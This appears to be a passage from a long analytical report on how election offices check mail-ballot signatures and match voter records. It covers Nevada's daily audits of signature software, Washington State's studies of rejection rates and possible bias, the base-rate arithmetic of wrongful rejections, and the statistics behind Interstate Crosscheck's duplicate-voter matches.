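
The rulings are weaker evidence about the software's error rate, because the judges were deciding whether the challengers had proved errors. When one witness declared that a signature from Clark County did not appear to match, the court answered that the witness had no evidence that the signature was not the voter's. A visible mismatch does not prove who signed, and in 2020 Nevada had not yet introduced the daily review of accepted signatures, which might have produced better evidence.

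### A columnist's envelopes

*Clark County election officials accepted my signature* describes a test that Joecks, a columnist for the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, ran during the 2020 election. He wrote the names of nine voters in his own handwriting, and each voter copied his version onto the return envelope. The county accepted eight of the nine. Two years later he repeated the test with 11 voters, and the county accepted six (Joecks, 2022, *Clark County accepted my signature on 6 mail ballot envelopes*).

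Joecks knew how each signature was made, which is an advantage over most evidence about signature checking. The method was also legal because every voter signed their own ballot, but for the same reason none of the 14 acceptances was a false acceptance in the strict sense. The test imitated an impostor who had never seen the voter's signature and did not try to copy it. The imitation was imperfect because the real voter held the pen and may have kept some of their own handwriting habits.

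The samples are also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 52 to nearly 100 percent with eight acceptances out of nine, and about 23 to 83 percent with six out of 11. These ranges overlap too much to establish whether the county improved, as Joecks said.

The test also cannot show whether the software or the staff accepted the envelopes. In 2020, the software accepted about three envelopes in ten. If it treated Joecks's envelopes like any others, it would have accepted two or three of the nine, and employees would have accepted the rest. The experiment is therefore probably evidence mainly of how people apply a legal standard that makes rejection difficult. Washington State's records are better evidence of how reliably people make that judgement.

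### One signature stops the machine

The federal voting system guidelines do not cover equipment that handles returned mail ballots, so Nevada wrote its own rules for signature software. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 293.269937* (2022), which took effect in January 2022, requires county clerks to test the device's accuracy before each election. The test must ensure that the device applies the same standards as a person would. Each day that the office processes mail ballots, election board officers who do not all belong to the same party must review at least 1 percent of the signatures the device verifies that day. The clerk must write a report of each audit.

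Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Requirements for daily audit of electronic device used to verify signatures* (2022), the clerk draws a random sample from the ballots that arrived in the 24 hours before a 3 p.m. cut-off and whose signatures the device verified. If the bipartisan team "rejects a signature that the electronic device verified", the device fails the audit. The clerk must immediately stop using it, notify the secretary of state in writing within 48 hours, and work with that office to find and fix the problem.

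The rule is strict, but one reviewer's doubt is not enough to trigger it. The team must reject the signature under the same procedure that staff use for other envelopes, which requires multiple, significant and obvious differences. The device can return to service once officials have implemented a solution.

The regulation does not require anyone to recheck signatures that the device accepted before it failed. Nevada's daily audit, unlike a risk-limiting audit, has no second stage with a larger sample. Officials could still re-examine the envelopes, but they could not withdraw ballots that workers had already separated from them.

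### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the officers find nothing wrong on any day of an election. Each wrong acceptance had a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample missed all *K* wrong acceptances is about 0.99 to the power *K*. At *K* = 298, that chance is 5 percent. The officers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the device made fewer than about 300 wrong acceptances.

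The calculation does not depend on the number of envelopes. An error count of 300 would be about 0.2 percent of the 136,000 signatures the device accepted in 2020, but 3 percent if it had accepted only 10,000. Nevada's fixed percentage limits the number of errors, which is easier to compare with a margin of victory than an error rate is. In Australia, EY checked a roughly fixed number of ballots in each state, which limits the error rate but allows more errors in larger states.

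| Share of accepted signatures re-examined | Wrong acceptances that a clean audit cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 298 |
| 2 percent | 148 |
| 5 percent | 58 |
| 10 percent | 28 |

Three hundred votes would not have mattered in the presidential contest but would matter in smaller ones. Joecks pointed out that fewer than 200 votes separated the candidates in State Senate District 5 in 2020, and that another state senator had won by 24 votes in 2018. If the device wrongly accepted 24 envelopes, a 1 percent sample would have only a 21 percent chance of including at least one of them.

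All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every wrong acceptance they see, but a good forgery may get past both the software and the reviewers. If reviewers recognised only three in ten, a clean 1 percent sample could not rule out about 1,000 wrong acceptances. Three in ten is the share of Joecks's 20 envelopes that the county stopped, but 20 envelopes are far too few for an estimate.

### When honest reviewers disagree

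The audit can also fail a good machine, because people do not always agree about a genuine signature. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1 percent of the genuine signatures that the software had accepted, the chance of 500 checks without a rejection would be 0.99 to the power 500, or 0.7 percent. The audit would then have a more than 99 percent chance of stopping the machine, even if the machine had never accepted a forgery. The last column below uses 1,364 checks, which is 1 percent of the signatures that Clark's software accepted in November 2020.

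| Genuine signatures that reviewers reject | Chance of failure in 500 checks | Chance of failure in 1,364 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 13% |

For a device to pass the daily audit regularly in a large county, reviewers must reject fewer than about one in 10,000 of the signatures it accepts. Such a low rate is possible because the software is supposed to choose the closest matches and the law makes rejection difficult. By comparison, Clark's staff rejected about one in 46 of the signatures that the software set aside in 2020.

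A long run of clean audits could also mean that reviewers defer to the machine. They know that the software has already accepted every signature in the sample, and that rejecting one will shut the machine down during the busiest weeks of the year. An office could test for this by adding envelopes the software had set aside, or signatures written by someone other than the voter, without telling reviewers which they were. A fuller audit design would include this test, but neither the statute nor the regulation requires it.

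A rule that tolerated some disagreements would be less sensitive to honest mistakes. But it would need an agreed figure for how often reviewers reject genuine signatures, which the state would first have to measure.

### Who draws the sample

Clark County would soon notice if an attacker made the software accept every envelope, because staff usually review at least 70 percent of them and would have none left to review. A more careful attacker would write a program that accepted a list of forged envelopes and scored the rest normally. The daily audit could expose this, but only if the sample does not depend on the replaced software.

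Nevada's regulation calls for a random sample without prescribing how to draw it. In Clark County, a program sets the sample size, and its report lists the chosen signatures and the total number the equipment matched. If the program takes both from the sorter, the attacker's software could leave out the attacker's envelopes. Georgia's public dice rolls and published manifests prevent this manipulation in the audit of the vote count. Clark could get an independent total by subtracting the number of envelopes staff reviewed from the number it received.

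The rules also do not specify whether the team must look at the paper envelope or may use the scanned image. If the team uses the image, it depends on the same camera as the software. A separate rule, *Section 293.336* of the Nevada Administrative Code (2022), requires counties to test that a device captures signatures clearly and accurately before they use it, but this test cannot establish that every later image is genuine.

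### The audit records

There is little public evidence of how these audits turned out. Under the regulation, each day's signed report goes to the county clerk's vaults and does not have to be published. No results from Clark or Washoe County's November 2026 audits are known to be public.

The best outside evidence comes from the Clark County Audit Department, which examined the paperwork. Its 2023 audit found that the election office listed the signatures it had reviewed each day but did not record how many the machine had accepted, so nobody could confirm that the sample reached 1 percent. For the follow-up, the auditors selected 18 dates from the 2024 general election. According to the department's *Election Mail in Ballot Follow Up Audit Committee Presentation* (2026), the reports by then included the totals, but the sample was still too small on some days because the program did not round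 up.

The shortfall would have been less than one signature a day, which makes almost no statistical difference. But it put the county below the legal minimum, and the office has since changed the program to always round up. The auditors considered the finding resolved after looking at a test report and a picture of the program code. They checked whether the reviews were large enough and properly documented, but did not report how many signatures the reviewers had rejected.

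### Washoe County's machine

Washoe County, which had no signature machine in 2020, has since bought one. The Nevada Independent's *Clark, Washoe election officials hope new technology will speed up ballot processing* (2024) reported that the county planned to introduce automatic signature checks for the November 2024 election. Its previous sorter was more than 15 years old and prone to shutting down. The county also planned to let members of the public test the feature before voting began.

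In 2026, Washoe County used a BlueCrest sorter with a threshold of 72. According to the county's *Observation Questions* (2026), a page of answers to election observers, the registrar's office and city clerks tested a "substantial volume" of signatures and chose 72 because every tested signature that reached that score also passed manual review.

That is a clearer reason than Clark gave the court for 40, but the 100 percent pass rate should be read with caution. The office did not give the number of signatures tested. If there were 3,000, a perfect result would still be consistent with a true disagreement rate of one in 1,000. The county also appears to have used the same signatures to choose the threshold and to measure its performance, which tends to produce a better result than new envelopes would. Nor did the office say whether the test included signatures written by anyone other than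 the voter. Without those, the test shows that people and software agree on genuine signatures, but not that either can detect a false one.

Ellington claims that any setting between 15 and 85 works about equally well. If that were true of the BlueCrest machine, testing to find the right number would have made little difference, but the two sorters may use different scales.

Washoe County has doubled the legally required sample to 2 percent, which halves the number of wrong acceptances that could remain after a clean audit, from about 300 to about 150. It also doubles the number of chances for an honest disagreement to stop the machine. The county's *Automatic Signature Verification* repeats the state's rule that the equipment fails if the team rejects a single signature.

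In November 2026, one observer asked how the public could verify that the machine was treating signatures fairly, given that nobody outside the office can inspect its settings or software. The office pointed to the accuracy test and the daily audits, which it described as "not directly visible". It also confirmed that the employees who review signatures by hand can see each voter's party affiliation. The office says that it follows the same procedures for all voters, but a reviewer does not need to know a voter's party to compare two signatures.

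### The decisions outside the sample

The daily audit covers only signatures that the software accepted. In Clark County, staff decide the other 75 to 80 percent, and nobody has to sample those decisions. The state does require clerks to audit employees who regularly check signatures, and to retrain or remove from that work anyone with an "irregular acceptance or rejection rate". The regulation does not define "irregular". These audits can identify an employee who is much stricter or more lenient than colleagues, but they cannot detect an error that the whole office makes.

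Voters are the main safeguard for rejected signatures. In the 2024 general election, 32,818 Nevada ballots, or 4.6 percent, needed a signature cure, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *2024 General Election Signature Cure*. Voters cured 23,644 of them, and the other 9,174 did not count. That was more than 30 times the number of wrong acceptances that could remain in one county after a clean 1 percent audit.

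The cure rate varies widely. In Clark County in 2020, 80 percent of voters with a questioned signature cured their ballots. A county spokesperson put the rate in previous elections at only about half, even though staff text, call, email and write to voters up to the deadline (Mother Jones, *Questionable Signature Matching Could Disqualify Thousands of Nevada Voters*, 2024). In Washoe County's June 2026 primary, voters cured 938 of 1,614 ballots, or 58 percent (Washoe County, 2026).

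The share of signatures that staff question varies too. All Voting is Local's *Cured Ballots in the Nevada 2026 Primary* (2026) compares three primaries using state data:

| Mail ballots that needed a cure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark County | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.87% |
| Washoe County | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Clark and Washoe had almost the same rate in November 2020, but by June 2026 their rates differed by a factor of three. Either Clark's voters had begun signing much more consistently or the county had changed how it judged signatures, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which. The same nonpartisan organisation puts Washoe's 2026 cure rate at 70 percent, well above the county's own figure.

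Statewide, voters aged 18 to 21 were the most likely to have their signatures questioned and the least likely to cure them. In both large counties, Asian and Pacific Islander voters had the highest rate of questioned signatures, followed by Hispanic voters. The software may contribute to these differences even though it cannot reject anyone. Voters whose signatures it accepts skip human review, so if it accepts older voters' signatures more readily, younger voters face more scrutiny. The published rates do not separate the software's effect from the staff's, and Nevada's daily audit could not detect a difference in the software's acceptance rates because it leaves out the signatures the software did not accept.

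The problem continued in the November 2026 election, when Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's how Nevada's mail and in-person voting works*, reported that about 2,300 ballots had needed a cure by the sixth day of early voting. The office learns that its doubt was mistaken when a voter cures a ballot, but if nobody responds, it does not learn whether an impostor signed the envelope or the voter missed the messages.

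## Washington State: rechecking human decisions about signatures

Nevada's daily audit checks the signature machine against human judgment, which makes sense only if the human reviewers are right. Washington State has some of the best public evidence on how often reviewers are right, because it votes by mail and staff compare the signatures in nearly all its counties. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2025), in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*, knew of only one county, Pierce, that used signature software.

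Reviewers' mistakes can matter in close contests. *The American Dilemma in Election Administration* (Herndon, 2026), a dissertation that reprints that study, reports that US officials rejected over 580,000 mail ballots in the 2024 general election, about 41 percent of them for a non-matching or incomplete signature. In California's 13th congressional district that year, 187 votes separated the candidates, and officials rejected more than 6,000 ballots for missing or non-matching signatures.

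### How a Washington county decides

An employee compares the signature on the envelope with those in the voter's file, most of which come from the state's driver licensing office. Allard, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, quote the state's criteria, which include general style, the proportions of letters and unusual traits. One distinctive trait is not enough to conclude that the same person signed both. A reviewer needs "a cluster of differences" to conclude that different people signed. When a signature shows neither a cluster of similarities nor a cluster of differences, the criteria leave the decision to the reviewer's judgement.

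If the employee doubts the signature, the county "challenges" the ballot. A second reviewer may accept it without contacting the voter. Otherwise the county sends a letter, and the voter has until the county certifies the results to fix the problem. The county canvassing board or its delegate makes the final decision. Counties can also resolve a challenge without sending a letter when people at one address sign each other's envelopes by mistake.

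### The State Auditor's sample

In 2020, the legislature ordered the State Auditor to find out whether counties were rejecting the right ballots. *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2022) examined the 2020 general election. Counties had rejected 0.72 percent of about 4.2 million ballots, excluding those that arrived late.

The auditors drew 7,257 envelopes at random from the 3,602,353 in 16 counties that keep images of signatures. They sampled accepted ballots and ballots rejected for a mismatch separately, and made sure that the sample included voters from particular minority groups and from both urban and rural areas. The check then had three stages:

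1. Parascript's SignatureXpert, the same vendor's software that Clark County's sorter uses, compared each envelope with the file. If the software and the county both accepted a signature, the auditors counted the decision as correct.
2. Auditors who had taken the same State Patrol training as county reviewers examined every pair on which the software and the county differed, and every pair that the software flagged as a possible forgery. In 542 cases, at least one auditor disagreed with the county. The majority disagreed with it in 201.
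3. Two experienced employees of the Secretary of State's office reviewed those 201 and disagreed with the county on 158.

The auditors scaled these results up to all the envelopes in the 16 counties and estimated that 98.7 percent of the counties' decisions were appropriate.

That percentage measures agreement, since no one at any stage asked voters whether the signatures were theirs. Reviewers at the second and third stages looked at the same images as the counties, and those at the second stage applied the same training, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If a good forgery got past both the software and the county, its acceptance counted as a correct decision and no person looked at it again.

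The remaining 1.3 percent implies doubtful decisions on about 47,000 envelopes, more than all the ballots that Washington rejected for signature problems in that election. In slides for a legislative committee, Nelson, Frank and Huynh (2022) split the 158 disagreements into 106 among 4,675 accepted ballots and 52 among 2,582 rejected ones. If the reviewers would have overturned the same share of all rejections, about 2 percent, those reversals would account for at most 600 envelopes. Nearly all of the 47,000 must then be envelopes that counties accepted and the reviewers would have stopped.

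It is very unlikely that 47,000 people voted with someone else's ballot. Some of the doubtful envelopes may come from people in the same household who signed each other's envelopes, which the counties had already resolved. Others may carry genuine signatures that had changed since the voter last renewed a driving licence. The auditors' disagreements with the counties are therefore a poor estimate of how many signatures the counties wrongly accepted.

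Reviewers disagreed with about 2.3 percent of acceptances in the raw sample, but the scaled-up figure for all decisions is 1.3 percent. The figures differ because the sample overrepresents some groups of voters, and reviewers must have doubted those groups' accepted signatures more often. Either these voters' signatures are less consistent, or reviewers judge them more strictly.

### Gaps by age, race and county

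The auditors also compared rejection rates across all ballots in the 2020 general election. Washington does not record voters' race, so they estimated it from surname, first name and neighbourhood.

| Group | Ballots rejected, excluding late ones |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 21 | 2.68% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.17% |
| White | 0.63% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.24% |
| Hispanic | 1.57% |
| Black | 2.49% |
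| Lowest county (Columbia) | 0.04% |
| Highest county (Franklin) | 1.50% |

These groups overlap, so the auditors fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Hispanic voters' raw rejection rate was 2.5 times that of White voters, but after adjusting for county, age, voting history and other factors, their odds of rejection were 1.28 times as high. For Black voters, the ratio fell from about 4 to 1.9.

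The adjusted figures may understate any bias because the model controls for whether officials had rejected the same voter's ballot in the August 2020 primary. If reviewers were biased then, part of the bias would appear in the model as an effect of the earlier rejection. Voters with an earlier rejection had nearly four times the odds of another rejection.

County was the most important factor in whether a ballot was rejected. For signature mismatches alone, the odds of rejection in two counties were more than 18 times those in Yakima County, the auditors' baseline. Counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept inconclusive signatures. They also cured 65 percent of challenged ballots, compared with 50 percent in the others. The auditors watched county officials argue over signatures and change their minds, and found that some looked for at least three similarities while others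 could not say how many they needed.

Stricter checks have led officials to doubt genuine voters elsewhere too. Votebeat (2024) reported that some election offices, especially in Maricopa County, Arizona's largest, had tightened their signature checks in response to unsubstantiated claims of widespread mail voting fraud. One voter there learned weeks later that officials had rejected his ballot because they did not believe he had signed it. A reviewer's decision thus depends partly on who signed and partly on how strict the office chooses to be.

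### Bias or the voters' own signatures

The auditors looked for bias in the 542 inconclusive pairs and found no pattern by race or ethnicity. They concluded that factors outside officials' control, such as language or cultural barriers, appeared to affect the rates. People who sign in a second language, for example, may sign less consistently. But the State Auditor also wrote that the office could not explain why the rates vary between groups.

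Herndon and colleagues dispute the explanation that Hispanic voters are simply less familiar with voting by mail. They analysed six November general elections from 2019 to 2024, classified voters by surname, and compared signature mismatches, which need a reviewer's judgement, with late ballots, which do not. They argue that if unfamiliarity were the cause, the gap between Hispanic and other voters should be similar for both.

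| Share of ballots rejected | White surnames | Hispanic surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Signature mismatch, whole state | 0.46% | 1.03% |
| Late, whole state | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| Signature mismatch, Franklin County | 0.41% | 1.62% |
| Signature mismatch, Yakima County | 0.09% | 0.39% |

The gap is much larger for mismatches, which is evidence against general unfamiliarity with the process as the cause, but does not rule out causes that affect only signatures. Young people's signatures change more, and Hispanic voters in Washington are younger on average. Herndon's dissertation, which uses data from California and Washington, finds that officials rejected non-White voters' ballots up to four times as often, but that age largely drives this relationship. Voters can also cure a mismatch but not a late ballot, so a group that receives or answers fewer letters will have more final rejections for mismatch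 even if reviewers treat every signature alike. Herndon and colleagues could not check this because the state's files record only the final status of each ballot.

The table also shows that rejection rates differed substantially between counties. Officials in Yakima County rejected Hispanic-surnamed voters at about the same rate as officials in Franklin County rejected White-surnamed ones. But in each of the nine central Washington counties that Herndon and colleagues examined, the rate was at least twice as high for Hispanic-surnamed voters, so differences between counties cannot explain the whole gap.

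### An experiment with genuine signatures

To remove differences between voters, Herndon and colleagues ran an online experiment in late 2022 in which they knew who had signed. They recruited 24 volunteers and randomly assigned each volunteer one of 15 typically White names or nine typically Hispanic names. Each volunteer signed the name once by hand, as on an envelope, and once on a digital pad, as at a licensing office. The researchers then asked 1,797 Washington residents to imagine they were election workers and to accept or reject each of the 24 pairs, all of which were genuine.

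Participants wrongly rejected about 42 percent of genuine signature pairs. They rejected 39.5 percent of the pairs with White names and 45.0 percent of those with Hispanic names. Weighting the sample to resemble the state's electorate narrows this gap from 5.5 to 4.1 percentage points.

The 42 percent is best read as the error rate of untrained people on a hard test, and election workers do far better. They see many more signatures, start from the presumption that a ballot is valid, and can refer doubtful cases to someone else. The participants had no training, and had one reference signature and two options to choose from. The volunteers were also signing names that weren't their own, which probably made their signatures less consistent than a voter's usual one.

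The gap in rejection rates between White and Hispanic names is weaker evidence of bias than its narrow margin of error suggests. Each name was always paired with the same volunteer's handwriting, so participants never saw the same signature under both a White and a Hispanic name. If the nine volunteers with Hispanic names happened to write less consistently, participants would have rejected more of their signatures even without bias. The researchers' statistical test accounts for differences among the 1,797 participants but not among the 24 signatures. If the rejection rates of individual pairs varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, random assignment would produce a gap of 5.5 points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. Showing every signature under both kinds of name, to different participants, would have solved the problem.

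In a second result, participants with stronger anti-immigrant attitudes accepted fewer of the Hispanic-named pairs than other participants did, but about as many of the White-named ones. Difficult handwriting alone should not have produced this pattern, because everyone saw the same signatures. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Together, the results make it likely that names influence some reviewers, but they do not show how much of the gap in real elections comes from bias.

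### When almost every signature is genuine

If very few envelopes had the wrong signature, most rejections by even accurate, unbiased reviewers would be wrong. The political scientist Alexander Street shows this in *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024) using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a county receives a million envelopes and someone other than the voter signed 100 of them. Reviewers catch 90 percent of those and wrongly reject 1 percent of genuine signatures. They correctly reject 90 envelopes and wrongly reject 1 percent of 999,900, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 rejections, or 0.9 percent, are correct. In symbols, if *b* is the base rate of wrong signers, *c* the share of them that reviewers catch, and *f* the false rejection rate, the share of rejections that are correct is

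*bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Improving *c* barely raises the share, which would reach only 1 percent even if reviewers caught all 100 wrong signers. The share depends mostly on the other two numbers, as the table shows for reviewers who catch 90 percent of wrong signers.

| Wrong signers per million envelopes | Genuine signatures that reviewers reject | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
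| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 47% |

The false rejection rate of 1 percent is realistic for a first look. *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that counties challenged 1.7 percent of ballots in general elections from 2020 to 2024. Of these challenges, 79 percent were for a signature that did not match, or about 1.3 percent of all ballots.

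The base rate of wrong signatures is much harder to estimate. Herndon's dissertation cites an estimate of one detected case of fraud per 1.7 million ballots, but that leaves out undetected fraud. It also leaves out innocent cases, such as household members who sign each other's envelopes or a parent who signs for a student. These may well be the most common kind of wrong signature.

Because nobody knows these numbers, estimates of wrongful rejection vary. Good Morning America reported in 2020 that Street estimated a 97 percent chance that a ballot rejected for its signature should have counted. Herndon and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for a figure of more than 80 percent, and calculate that Washington wrongly rejected over 100,000 ballots between 2019 and 2024. All these figures come from assumptions about accuracy and base rates, not from tracing the rejected voters. In all these estimates,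 and in every row of the table, most rejections are wrong.

Street also predicted that election workers, who want to count valid ballots, would try to correct for their own mistakes. In the data, workers do appear to learn from past errors and reject fewer signatures. That protects voters, but it makes the decisions less useful as ground truth. If a county becomes more lenient after many cures, it may accept a signature that it would have rejected in the previous election. Greater leniency also lets more wrong signers through.

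### What cures reveal

A cure is the closest thing to ground truth that election offices routinely collect, because it brings in evidence from outside the signature. Allard and colleagues found that Washington counties challenged 373,868 ballots across the primaries and general elections from 2020 to 2024, and that about 60 percent of them were cured. The cure rate rose from 55.1 percent in the August 2020 primary to 68.9 percent in the August 2024 primary.

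The 60 percent cure rate is not exactly the share of first decisions that were wrong. About a quarter of the challenges concerned envelopes with no signature, which staff were right to question. Even if voters cured all of those, the cure rate for mismatches alone would be about 47 percent. Washington also counts a ballot as cured if a second reviewer accepted it, so some cures record only a disagreement between two employees.

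A voter's response is not perfect proof either. The county sends the voter a letter and compares the signature on the returned form with the one on the envelope. A stranger who stole a ballot would probably never see the letter, but a spouse or flatmate who had signed the envelope could also sign the form, and the signatures would match.

The uncured ballots are the larger problem because the cure rate doesn't show how many were signed by someone other than the voter. Suppose reviewers question 100 signatures and voters confirm 60 of them. All 100 signatures could be genuine, with 60 percent of the voters replying. Or 25 could be someone else's, with 80 percent of the 75 genuine signers replying. Both cases leave 40 ballots uncured.

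Some of the voters who did not respond to the letter certainly signed their own envelopes. InvestigateWest's *Latino voters have higher than average ballot signature rejection rates* describes Marissa Reyes, whose signature Benton County questioned in the August 2020 primary. The letter went to her home in Prosser, but she had left for New York, where she had just finished college. The county rejected her ballot before she and her parents could resolve the problem. Young people are more likely to be challenged and more likely to be away from home, so the uncured ballots probably include many genuine signatures. Allard and colleagues suggest that people who vote close to election day may also ignore the letter because they think the result is already known.

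An office could learn more by trying much harder to reach a random sample of voters with uncured ballots, by telephone or in person. This would help separate genuine voters who missed the letter from people who never signed.

Cures provide no information about accepted signatures, because counties don't write to those voters. A good first step would have been to telephone the voters behind the 106 acceptances that reviewers doubted in the Auditor's sample. The calls could have shown whether the counties had accepted a signature by someone other than the voter or the reviewers had misjudged a genuine one.

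### Software that learns from reviewers

Election offices hold millions of past decisions on matching and non-matching signatures, but these can be poor labels for training software. In the example of a million envelopes, 9,999 of the 10,089 rejected signatures belong to the right voter. A model trained on those labels would mostly learn what makes an honest person's signature look doubtful to a reviewer, such as an unsteady hand, youth or a poor image from a licensing office. If reviewers were stricter with some names, and the rejected signatures had features in common, the model could learn to be stricter with them too, even if it never saw the printed names.

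It is not known whether any election vendor trains its software this way. Herndon and colleagues note that little is known about how vendors train these tools or how accurate they are, because the tools are proprietary.

Auditing software against reviewers has the same flaw. Consider three programs that check the same million envelopes:

| Program | Agreement with reviewers | Genuine signatures stopped | Wrong signers accepted |
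|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts every envelope | 99.0% | 0 | 100 |
| Copies the reviewers | 100% | 9,999 | 10 |

The perfect program disagrees with the reviewers 10,009 times, and the program that checks nothing disagrees 10,089 times. An auditor who measured only agreement could not tell these two apart in practice, and would choose the program that repeats every human mistake over both.

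Washington counties rejected only 0.72 percent of ballots for reasons other than lateness, so a program that accepted every envelope would have matched more than 99 percent of their final decisions. The Auditor's reviewers, who examined the signatures, agreed with the counties 98.7 percent of the time.

Testing agreement separately on accepted and rejected signatures would catch the program that accepts everything, but it would still mark down the perfect program for accepting the 9,999 genuine signatures that reviewers had rejected. Using signatures whose writers are known avoids this problem. A state could collect thousands of pairs like the 24 that Herndon and colleagues used, add imitations by other people, and test both its reviewers and its software on them.

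### The case for consistency

Parascript claims that its software is more reliable than even well-trained staff and that its results are consistent. Testing the first claim would require signatures with known authors. The second is easier to accept, since a program with fixed settings normally gives the same score whenever it compares the same two images. Human reviewers are less consistent. In the Auditor's review, members of the same team disagreed about many signatures, and so did the Secretary of State's employees.

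If every Washington county used the same program and threshold, differences in local strictness could no longer produce an eighteenfold gap between counties at that step. Officials could leave the voter's name and party out of the comparison. They could also rerun a whole election's envelopes at a new threshold to see which voters it would affect, which is impossible with temporary workers.

But a consistent program also repeats its mistakes. Half of human reviewers might accept the signature of a voter with a tremor, while a program might reject it in every election. If all 39 counties used the same program and it scored young people's signatures too low, it would do so across the state. Herndon and colleagues suggest that counties consider such software to reduce human subjectivity, but only with rigorous public audits, tests on a representative range of voters, and trained people who can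 override it.

A state that adopted the software would still have to decide how many genuine voters to stop for each wrong signer it catches. The public may offer little guidance on this. In the survey experiments in *Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally but had no clear idea how confident a system should be before officials reject a ballot.

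## Interstate Crosscheck and Wisconsin: matching records to find duplicate and moved voters

Election offices match records by computer to help decide who should stay on the voter roll, and a voter removed by mistake may have to register again before voting. Examining two matched records more closely rarely shows whether they belong to one person, or where that person now lives. Researchers found evidence from outside the records about the matches in two American programmes. Interstate Crosscheck was a group of states that compared their rolls to find people registered in more than one of them. In 2017, Wisconsin compiled a list of voters who appeared to have moved.

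### Why election offices match records

Voter rolls quickly become outdated. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) explain in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* that about 10 percent of Americans move each year, and that many never tell their old election office. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *ERIC Featured at Major IBM Conference* (2013) reports that one in eight registrations was inaccurate or no longer valid, and that about 2.75 million people were registered in more than one state. Federal law requires officials to make a reasonable effort to remove voters who have died or moved. According to a statement at a US House Committee on House Administration hearing, outdated records are riskier in states such as California, which mail a ballot to every registered voter, because live ballots then go to the wrong addresses.

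Record linkage means deciding which entries in two lists refer to the same person. It is easy if both lists contain the same unique number for each person, such as a full Social Security number. Without one, officials have to compare combinations of fields such as name, address and date of birth, as the National Academies' *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010) explains. Matching software may require the chosen fields to agree exactly, or it may score how well they agree and treat pairs that score above a threshold as matches.

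Whether a missed match or a false match harms the voter depends on what officials use the match for. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the statistical literature, describes a Georgia law that required a new registration to match driver or Social Security records exactly. A typing error or an outdated record could put the registration on hold, so the harm came from missed matches. When officials look for duplicates, the harm comes from matching two different people. Allowing small spelling differences makes missed matches less likely but false matches more likely.

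### How two people come to match

Suppose two states each have 500 voters with the same first and last name, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,260 days. Pairing each voter in one state with each voter in the other gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 18,260 chance of sharing a birth date, so about 14 pairs will match by coincidence on first name, last name and date of birth. Each of these matches is between two different people, even though the records contain no typing errors. Fifteen such states form 105 pairs of states, which would give about 1,400 chance matches for this one name.

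Real birth dates are not spread evenly. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name are often close in age. If all the voters in the example were born within 20 years, the two states would have about 34 chance matches instead of 14. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that women called June were often born in June and that many people called Josefina were born on 19 March, the name's feast day. Clerks also sometimes enter the first of the month when they don't know a birth date. In a national file of people who voted in 2012, 14 percent were listed as born on the first of a month, compared with an expected 3 percent.

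Also requiring a match on the last four digits of the Social Security number would cut the expected 14 chance matches to about 0.001, because two different people share those digits about once in 10,000 times. But many registration records lack those digits.

### Counting double votes without naming the voters

Crosscheck matched voter rolls by first name, last name and birth date, according to ProPublica. This is a fixed rule, not one learned from data. Kansas ran the programme, which in 2012 handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. Crosscheck later publicised 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

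Goel and colleagues used a commercial file of 126 million vote records from across the country to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They excluded records with first-of-the-month birthdays and records from seven states with poor data, where many fathers and sons seemed to have been given the same birth date. Among the remaining 104 million records, 763,133 pairs shared a first name, last name and date of birth.

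They did not try to decide which pairs were double voters. They estimated how many pairs coincidence would produce and subtracted that number. Take 100 voters with the same name, born in the same year. They form 4,950 pairs, and if birthdays fall evenly over the year, about 13.6 of those pairs will share one. If the file has 16 such pairs, about 2.4 are left over as apparent double votes. In symbols, if *n* is the number of vote records with that name and birth year, *m* the number of pairs with the same birthday, and *s* the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday, the estimate is

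(*m* − *s* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − *s*).

If birthdays were spread evenly across the year, *s* would be 1 in 365. For a name like June it is larger, and the researchers estimated it from the birthdays of everyone with that first name.

Adding up the groups gave an estimate of 21,724 double votes in 104 million records. Scaling up to account for the excluded records raised the estimate to about 33,000 among 129 million voters, or one in 4,000. An older method that ignored the changing popularity of names would have estimated about 200,000 double votes in the same records. By the new estimate, 97 percent of the matching pairs were two separate people who had each voted once.

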